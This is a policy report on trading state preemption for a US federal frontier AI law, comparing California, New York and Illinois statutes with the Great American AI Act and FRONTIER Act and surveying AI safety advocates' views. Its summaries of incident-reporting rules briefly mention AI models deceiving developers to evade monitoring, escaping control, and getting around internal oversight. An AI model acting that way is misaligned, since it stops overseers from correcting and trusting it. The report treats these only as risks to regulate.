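# AI Safety Advocates and the Trade of State Preemption for a Federal Frontier AI Law

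## What is federal preemption, and what would be traded for it?

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Since 2025, members of the United States Congress have proposed using it in a bargain over frontier models, the general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose training takes the most computing power. Federal law would require the companies that build these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents; some versions add outside audits. In return, the companies would be exempt from some or all of the rules that states impose on them. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI would get federal rules covering every large developer in the country, but would give up the laws that three states have already enacted and any stronger ones that a state might have passed while the preemption lasted.

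Congress has not passed such a law, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own. AI safety advocates disagree about whether the trade is worth making, partly because "preemption" covers so much. A preemption clause can override a single reporting deadline or nearly every state AI law.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts the case law into two kinds. Express preemption happens when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Implied preemption happens when a court infers from the structure and purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law, even if the statute doesn't say so. Sometimes the court finds that federal regulation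 fills a whole field, as it does in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption, which is more often relevant to AI, arises when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals.

Suppose a state requires every large developer to undergo an annual independent audit, while federal law requires the developer only to publish a safety plan and contains nothing about state law. The developer can do both, so an argument that it cannot comply with both laws looks weak. Its lawyers would have a stronger argument that Congress chose publication alone as a uniform national rule, and that the audit interferes with that choice. The Supreme Court has accepted similar arguments in other industries. The state would respond with the presumption against preemption, under which courts read federal law as leaving the states' traditional power over health and safety intact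 unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. But the Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts have since split on that question.

An express clause does not settle everything either. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced certain state injury claims even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. The audit in the example would probably survive a federal statute that does not address preemption, but perhaps only after years of litigation. Anyone who wants the audit to survive therefore has good reason to seek explicit protection for it in the statute.

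### Ceiling, floor and moratorium

Congress can write the text in several ways, and the same audit fares differently under each.

Under **ceiling preemption**, federal law bars states from requiring more than it does on the same matter. The audit requirement is preempted even if a developer could easily comply with it, and states can require no more than the published safety plan.

Under **floor preemption**, federal law sets a minimum. It would override a state rule that let developers keep their plans secret, but the audit requirement would stand because it protects the public more than the federal rule does. The developer would then have to meet the federal requirement plus whatever the strictest state adds, rather than the single set of rules it wanted. The leading House bill moved toward this approach in November 2026.

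A **moratorium** is a ban on state AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules in their place. It would block the audit requirement, and there might be no federal safety plan either. Congress considered a moratorium in 2025. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington privacy think tank, it began as a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Negotiators cut it to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget package.

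Congress could also resolve the audit dispute by requiring the audit itself. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a version of that proposal from Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. He wants Congress to match the strongest protections that states have enacted and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, described the industry's goal as a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. The two positions differ over future state laws. If Congress only matched today's strongest state rule, companies could still face a stronger one next year, whereas a federal ceiling would prevent that.

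### Savings clauses and sunsets

A savings clause limits how much state law a preemption clause overrides by listing the kinds of state law that the federal statute leaves alone. Its effect depends greatly on its exact wording, according to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022).

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026, shows how much the effect of preemption depends on its wording. The draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It would leave in place laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after deployment, such as how companies distribute, offer or use AI products. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. A law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly easy to preserve. If the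 same law also required changes to how a developer trains or tests the model before release, a court would have to decide whether it counts as regulating development.

The audit raises the same problem. A state could argue that its auditor checks documents a developer must publish when it releases a model. The developer could reply that most of what those documents describe, such as risk assessments, safeguards and the use of models inside the company, happens before release. The developer's argument is stronger, and the Future of Privacy Forum likewise expects the clause to affect the three state frontier laws most.

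The draft's preemption clause has a three-year sunset, meaning that it would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The effect depends on what else expires. If only the preemption clause expires, the federal duties continue and states may add their own laws. If the whole statute expires, states regain their authority but the federal rules end. Because Congress could renew preemption, a sunset does not guarantee safety advocates that it will end. Some state legislators think three years is too long. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, told the panel that Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

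### What the three state laws require

The first of the three state laws was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers on March 27, 2026 (dates from Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

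All three use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core regulatory template. They define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

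The table follows the statutory texts: *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws; the New York State Legislature's amendment, *A. 9449*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's starting date comes from Goodwin. A "large" developer had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

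| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; heavier duties for large developers | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| Safety plan | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | The same, and the plan must go into detail | The same as California, from January 1, 2028 |
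| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
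| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with later dates as above |

In early December 2026, then, only California's law was in force, and the one audit requirement was more than a year away.

None of the three laws specifies how safe a model has to be. A large developer writes its own plan, and the state's attorney general can sue if the developer fails to publish it or breaks it. The Illinois auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the company, sees unredacted material and reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied, but does not have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The House draft would have gone further than any state law by having federally licensed private assessors make that judgment.

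The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must report one kind of event even if no one has been harmed: a model deceiving the developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the civil penalties in the table apply only to large ones. For a company with annual revenue just over the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

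Still, the states would lose more than these provisions under a ceiling. New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including further reporting requirements, without another vote by the legislature. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers to the authorities and require large companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

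The state legislatures also expected Congress to act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. New York has a similar arrangement but still requires a copy of each report. Illinois lets developers satisfy its whole act by complying with a federal standard, provided that the standard includes audits substantially as strict as the state's. This is close to floor preemption, except that the state decides whether the federal rule is strong enough. California and Illinois have also barred their own cities from regulating how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk, so neither state objects in principle to a higher level of government overriding a lower one.

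### Who counts as an AI safety advocate

AI safety advocates are the groups, analysts and company staff whose main stated concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, names Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. The first two fit this definition, while the third is an economic-policy group. Company staff belong in the category as individuals, so an engineer's concern about catastrophe does not make their employer's lobbying position a safety position.

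Child-safety, labour, civil-rights and consumer groups often oppose preemption too, but mostly to protect other laws, such as state rules on chatbots for children, deepfakes, hiring software and personal data, or Connecticut's new requirement that employers tell the state when mass layoffs are related to AI. The 2025 moratorium threatened many such rules at once. A clause confined to the development of frontier models would leave most of them in force, but it would override almost everything that safety advocates have won in the states. The wording that most reassures the other groups can therefore leave safety advocates with all of the losses, and they have to judge whether the federal rules they get in return are worth it.

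Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and wants the federal government to address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That sounds like half of the bargain, but he opposes the three-year preemption in the proposed federal frontier law. He also plans to bring back his Utah bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

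His position also shows that praising a bill is different from accepting its preemption clause. An advocate can welcome a bill's transparency rules and lobby to remove the clause, or consider the rules too weak and accept the clause anyway because a better offer seems unlikely. An advocate who calls a draft a serious step has not thereby accepted the trade, which requires agreeing to give up particular state laws, such as SB 53. Most who would consider the trade attach conditions.

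## What has Congress offered since 2025?

Between the spring of 2025 and July 2026, members of Congress and the White House made six attempts to preempt state AI laws. The first would have freed AI companies from most state AI laws without imposing any duties on them in return. The sixth, a House bill from July 2026, would impose heavier duties on the largest developers than any state does and would bar state laws on only three subjects. Over time, the proposals restricted states less and required more of developers, but the bans did not get steadily shorter. The first would have lasted ten years and the one in a June 2026 draft three years, while the one in the July bill has no end date.

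### From the moratorium to the White House framework

The 2025 moratorium would have taken the most authority from the states. It covered almost any state law aimed specifically at AI, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it spared laws that counted as "facilitating" AI. It would have placed no new obligations on developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the federal replacement as "essentially nothing".

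Supporters of preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stops states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects that the tax law covered one well-defined activity, while the proposed moratorium on state AI laws had no such limits. The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium on July 1, 2025. That vote is weak evidence of how senators would vote on trading preemption for a federal law, because the moratorium offered nothing in return.

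In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF, 2026). House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. They could not gather enough support, and Congress passed the bill in December without it. Neither chamber voted on adding preemption to the bill, so there is no settled text to show what powers states would have lost or what obligations developers would have had. In December Trump instead issued an executive order on state AI laws.

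On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework with recommendations for Congress but no bill. According to Bullock, the administration had until that spring dismissed national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Also in March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which aimed to create a broad national framework for AI. Congress enacted neither proposal, and in June the Future of Privacy Forum still saw little progress toward enactment for any of the AI bills before Congress.

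### What developers would owe under the Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos prompted her to act. The developer Anthropic announced that model, which had unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. On June 4, the two released the Great American AI Act (GAAIA) as a discussion draft with two more members from each party. In a joint op-ed, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state but people use them in all fifty.

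Title I of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers frontier models and uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. It sorts developers by their revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates. A company with more than $50 million would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the government about safety incidents. A company with more than $500 million would count as large and would also need a safety plan and outside assessments. The state laws set no minimum revenue for coverage. A start-up with a frontier model and almost no sales would therefore have no obligations under the draft, whereas SB 53 already requires it to report incidents.

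A large developer's **safety plan** would have to explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests whether a model crosses them, and decides whether to release the model or use it internally. It would also have to cover outside testing, protecting the model's weights from theft, responding to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The company would have to follow the plan, review it yearly, and publish and justify any significant change within 30 days.

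Bullock notes that some of this language comes almost word for word from SB 53. He still thinks the federal version would achieve more, because the Commerce Department could write rules on the minimum quality of the plans. He cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones plan that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's financial regulator can write some rules, but Bullock doubts that it could supervise Californian software companies with the same rigour.

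The draft would require **incident reports** for more events than the state laws do. Developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if no death or injury resulted, as well as any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The draft leaves out one event the state laws include, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Developers would have 15 days to report, as in California, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

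The largest addition is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Every large developer would have to hire an IVO, which would report twice a year on whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own plan. The IVO would also judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough.

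The draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation that makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk. If two models carried the same chance of helping someone kill thousands of people, an IVO could approve one and fault the other solely because the first had much larger expected benefits.

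The draft also leaves unclear what happens after an IVO finds fault. It penalizes not hiring an IVO, refusing it access, not filing the required report after an audit, misrepresenting the facts in that report, and not keeping records, but it lists no penalty for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. Bullock thinks CAISI might fill the gap through rules but would prefer that the statute grant this power clearly, since courts have grown sceptical of agencies that stretch their authority in this way.

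**Penalties** are up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that kept its safety plan off its website for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The federal penalty appears tougher than California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, though the Future of Privacy Forum is less sure because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue under the federal law. If the US Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

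The draft's transparency duties, IVO system and statutory authority for CAISI would all expire after three years, on the same date as preemption, unless Congress renewed them. Since large developers would have a year to comply, the main duties would bind them for only about two of those years. The whistleblower protection has no expiry date, but it covers only people who report violations of federal law. Bullock sees little value in that, because state laws already protect such reports.

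### Would GAAIA displace the three state frontier laws?

Accounts of the draft conflicted on this point, largely because of a document from one of its sponsors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) has one heading for state laws that GAAIA would "federalize" and another for those it would "preempt". SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 appear under the first. The second lists California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated media. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* accordingly named the training-data law as the notable state law that would be lost. Readers of these accounts could have concluded that SB 53 would stay in force.

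The text of the draft rules that out for the core of all three laws. Section 121 has "Federalization" in its title, but its operative sentence is an ordinary ban, under which no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The words "continue in effect" extend the ban to existing laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* observed that the bill makes no distinction between federalization and preemption. The bill's definition of development includes deciding, before release, whether a model meets safety thresholds, which is the main subject of the plans that the three states require.

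The *Section-by-Section Summary* by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office does not name the three laws, but it describes section 121 of the draft as preempting any state law that targets the development of AI models, which all three do. "Federalize" was accurate only in the sense that similar duties would have continued under federal law. California could have enforced the federal version but could not have enforced its own law or made it stricter.

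The draft's exemption for activities at or after release might have preserved some parts of the state laws, such as the duties to publish a report on release day and report incidents involving models already on the market.

Other commentators claimed the opposite, that the clause would displace only the frontier laws. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so courts have no firm precedent to apply. AB 2013 is also a clear counterexample, because Trahan's own office listed it as preempted even though it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

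### What developers would owe under the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors never introduced GAAIA. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which keeps GAAIA's part on frontier models and drops nearly everything else, including the whistleblower section. The bill went to a House committee, and by November its sponsors were rewriting its preemption clause.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developer, and each tier owes everything that the tier below it owes. The bottom tier takes in anyone who trains a frontier model, whatever their revenue. The upper two depend on revenue and on spending on AI development, both totalled over the preceding 36 months and counted with affiliates:

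- A **large** developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large** developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

These tests classify companies differently from the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that has trained a frontier model, earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be large under the bill but small under California's SB 53. An established firm with a frontier model, $600 million in annual revenue and only $400 million of AI spending over three years would be large under SB 53 but not under the bill.

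The Commerce Department could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This matters most for the computing threshold, because advances in algorithmic efficiency, which the bill directs officials to consider, let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If dangerous models appeared below the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

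Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The list of incidents again includes stolen weights and loss of control, even if no one is injured. It restores the states' category for models that deceive their developers and drops GAAIA's category for failed safety measures.

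Large developers would have to publish a safety plan much like the one GAAIA would require. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for these plans, which would make it harder for a developer to keep a plan as thin as xAI's. Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They would have to register and disclose their major owners, or pay $10,000 for each day without a current filing.

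GAAIA had the same IVO check compliance and judge safeguards, but the FRONTIER Act splits these tasks. Each large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to examine whether it had substantially complied with its own plan and the reasons for any departures. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

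This is similar to the Illinois audit, and a criticism Bullock makes of that audit also applies here. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete to cause the least trouble. The bill would require a federal licence for IVOs but not for these compliance auditors.

Only very large developers would need an IVO. The same cost-benefit standard as in GAAIA would apply. The IVO would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. The company would send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the assessment. If new evidence later overturned a finding that the safeguards were adequate, the IVO would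 have seven days to report it.

The licensing rules give IVOs a reason to be candid. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the company had failed to act. GAAIA included no such defence. Both bills protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

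The maximum penalty for breaching the reporting, audit and IVO duties remains $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general would keep the secondary role they had under GAAIA. Ignoring an IVO's recommendations would still carry no explicit penalty. But the bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders, backed by civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and by criminal penalties. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary.

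### What section 9 would take from the states

The preemption clause is section 9(b). No state or locality may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of three areas, which the bill defines at length:

- **Transparency:** what a developer must disclose about how it manages catastrophic risks, about its tests for them, or about a model's characteristics where these bear on such risks.
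- **Audits and verification:** any assessment by an outsider of how a developer handles catastrophic risks, or of whether it complies with rules about them.
- **Incident reports:** what a developer must report to a state about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

Section 9(c) then lists four kinds of state law that the bill leaves alone:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
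- laws on the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers and users, such as consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws, provided they put no substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release;
- laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems, including rules on sexual content, self-harm, age verification and parental controls;
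- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

This is much narrower than GAAIA. California's training-data and watermarking laws would survive, since neither concerns catastrophic risk. The incident clause reaches furthest beyond the safety advocates' own issues, because its first part covers incidents involving any AI model, catastrophic or not. Suppose a state made AI companies report cases in which a chatbot had encouraged an adult's suicide. Section 9(c) protects laws about minors, but this law concerns adults, and a developer could argue that it demands the kind of report that section 9(b) forbids. The state would answer that the clause is titled "Frontier AI incident reporting" and that the law regulates the company as a provider of chatbots.

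The FRONTIER Act has no sunset for either its preemption or its federal duties. The three-year sunset mentioned in press accounts is in GAAIA. The FRONTIER Act is therefore harsher on states than GAAIA in one respect, since only another act of Congress could restore their authority over the three preempted areas. But the federal duties would not lapse after three years either.

The FRONTIER Act does not define "new" in section 9(b), so its effect on existing state laws is unclear. If an obligation is new only when a state creates it after the federal law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive. If it is new when it goes beyond the federal duties, a state could keep enforcing whatever matches those duties. GAAIA avoided this problem by barring states from letting such laws "continue in effect", a phrase with no equivalent in the FRONTIER Act.

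The sponsors' intent is clearer than the bill's wording. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A court would not have to follow a summary from one member's office. But the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and it would have little effect at first if it spared the statutes it was written to displace. The clause would probably displace the three states' laws, though the states would have a serious argument that it does not.

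### Which state laws would survive?

The table assumes that Congress enacted each proposal as written before 2027. The last row covers a hypothetical state law, passed in 2027, that requires a yearly outside audit of how frontier developers test their models and manage catastrophic risk before release. No court has interpreted any of these clauses, so the entries are predictions based on the wording.

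| Would it survive? | 2025 moratorium, ten-year version | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | No, until 2035 | Safety plans: no, for three years. Duties at or after release: arguable | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports: probably not, with no end date. Whistleblower protections: probably |
| New York: RAISE Act | No, until 2035 | As for SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports: probably not, with no end date. Ownership filings: probably |
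| Illinois: SB 315 | No, until 2035 | As for SB 53; audits: no, for three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports: probably not, with no end date. Whistleblower protections and ownership filings: probably |
| New state audit law of 2027 | No, until 2035 | No, for what remains of the three years | No, with no end date |

Protections and filings are marked "probably" in the last column because of what section 9 leaves out. It does not mention retaliation against employees, and the ownership and business information that large developers must file with New York and Illinois contains nothing about catastrophic risk. The new audit law has the weakest case for surviving the FRONTIER Act, because audits are one of the three areas section 9 covers and the law would be "new" on any reading of the word.

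Suppose California went beyond requiring audits and banned companies from releasing a frontier model without specified safeguards against helping with biological weapons. GAAIA would very probably block that law, because it regulates what a developer must do before release. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act does not clearly cover it, since a ban on release is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. However, the Act's savings clauses would not protect the law, and developers would argue that it obstructs the federal system for judging the same risk. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, California might therefore still be able to stop a company from releasing a model, even though it could not require the company to publish a safety plan.

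## Who in the AI safety community would accept a deal, and on what conditions?

Some AI safety advocates want a federal frontier law enough to give up state laws for it, but praise for the FRONTIER Act is a poor guide to how many would accept its preemption clause. Less than a week after the bill appeared, the office of its Democratic sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, published ten favourable comments from analysts and groups in *What They're Saying* (2026). Only two mention preemption. Both came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, and one asked the sponsors to delay preemption. The other commenters' longer writings give a better idea of what they would accept in a trade, and some of them had set out terms before Congress had a bill.

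### Proposals made before there was a bill

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a detailed offer in autumn 2025, soon after California enacted SB 53. His main worry was that states would overregulate AI, so he came to the bargain from the other side. He makes the argument in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter:

1. Frontier models can give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and the risk is large enough to justify modest action.
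2. Government rules on how to reduce that risk would probably cause more problems than they solved. The law should instead make developers tell the public what they are doing about it.
3. Courts can already hold AI companies liable for harm under the common law, because AI lacks the legal shield that protects websites from many lawsuits.
4. State AI laws would hold back the technology through sheer number and variety, even if they never conflicted.
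5. Congress should therefore require disclosure permanently and stop states from legislating in a few areas for three years.

Ball (2025) turned this into a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. A company that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research and development over 36 months would have to publish a safety plan, even if it had nothing on sale. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users would generally also have to publish how they intend their models to behave. In return, states could not impose new obligations on how developers train, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause repeats much of Ball's wording, including the phrase "new substantive obligations", but applies it to other subjects and omits his three-year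 limit.

For anyone worried about catastrophe, Ball's third premise is the weakest. Courts award damages after the harm has happened, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay. His draft also set no deadline for reporting incidents. It only required developers' plans to include commitments to report them, while SB 53 already gave developers 15 days.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, responded about a week later. He wanted stronger federal rules than Ball had offered and was willing to accept fairly broad preemption to get them. His argument, Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, is mostly about political power:

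1. Voters increasingly care about AI, but their concerns are jobs and child safety, not catastrophic risk.
2. Groups that work on those issues will come to dominate AI policy, and they have little reason to spend their influence on frontier rules.
3. Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund with an initial $100 million, can frighten legislators away from safety groups. It can also get frontier clauses cut from larger bills, because few voters would notice.
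4. The industry's influence will shrink too as the public turns against AI, so it has reason to make concessions while it is still strong.
5. Safety advocates and industry should therefore strike a deal before the November 2026 midterm elections.

Leicht thought Ball's offer would not persuade safety groups, because it largely wrote SB 53 into federal law and Congress seemed unlikely to override SB 53 anyway. He wanted at least fairly hands-off testing of models before release, or minimal regulation of the developer as a company. He also conceded that safety groups would hurt their relations with allies if the allies found out about the talks, and advised both sides to negotiate quietly until a deal was close.

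Leicht's forecast has fared badly so far. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a more pressing political issue, and doubted that warning shots would be enough. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, which influenced both Trahan and the White House. The bill that followed in July 2026 included provisions for outside audits and government-licensed assessors, and it preempted less state law than Leicht had been ready to concede. Advocates who held out in 2025 therefore got a better offer. But Congress has not passed the bill, and Leicht had warned that even if the two camps reached a deal, it might never become law.

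Other writers focused on limiting what states would lose. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argued that Congress has never settled the division of power over an important new technology all at once. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left in place state rules on matters such as airport zoning. Congress took over regulation of interstate wholesale electricity sales in 1935, about half a century after homes first had power, and left retail sales to the states. Bullock concluded that preemption should cover only narrow, well-understood categories of state law, match whatever federal policy accompanies it, and leave room for later correction.

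He thought Ball's draft met that standard better than the other public proposals, though he declined to say whether the trade was a good one. He found the mental health category much too broad and suggested two years of preemption instead of three. AI can change a lot in three years, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote. The history supports his case for narrow clauses, but Congress can correct a law gradually only if it returns to the subject, and Bullock acknowledges that polarisation has made this harder than in the twentieth century.

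Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considered a different trade in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* (2026), his response to the White House's March outline. He refused to support the outline because it would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them with even a transparency requirement. But he could imagine accepting a well-written bill if it exempted state laws on frontier risk. Such a bill would override many other state AI laws but keep the frontier-risk laws that Leicht was prepared to trade for federal versions.

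### Who accepted the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause?

The clearest acceptance came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Samuel Hammond, its AI policy director, endorsed the bill without reservation and praised it for focusing on a handful of companies through "a coherent federal standard". His colleague Daniel King defended the preemption clause as well scoped. King asked for two changes, both to the federal duties. Officials could lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, and a developer would count as "very large" if it passed either the revenue test or the spending test. Under the bill as introduced, a company with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion on a frontier model without needing an IVO assessment.

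Leicht also endorsed the bill, calling it "actually worth going for". He valued federal third-party evaluation as a quick way for the government to learn what happens inside AI companies, including how they use unreleased models. His comment does not mention preemption, but he had been willing to accept a broader clause the year before, so he is unlikely to object to this one.

Bullock praised the FRONTIER Act more strongly, calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Weeks earlier he had called GAAIA net-negative as written because of its preemption. He had said a one-to-one exchange would change his mind, with Congress overriding state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incidents and enacting robust federal rules on the same subjects. He called that "a very reasonable compromise" and predicted that most of the AI safety community would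 then support the bill or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange. Bullock endorsed it and accepted this kind of preemption in principle, but he still wanted some flaws fixed and did not specify them, so his endorsement does not mean he approved every word of section 9.

AVERI welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. It would apparently accept the trade on that condition. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, said the narrower preemption clause and strong auditing provisions should give people confidence that Congress was worth engaging with.

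Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, was more guarded. Encode had sponsored SB 53, one of the laws the bill would probably displace. He said the bill was "meaningfully better than GAAIA" and a step in the right direction, but that important issues remained. He welcomed the revision without committing Encode to support the bill or its preemption clause.

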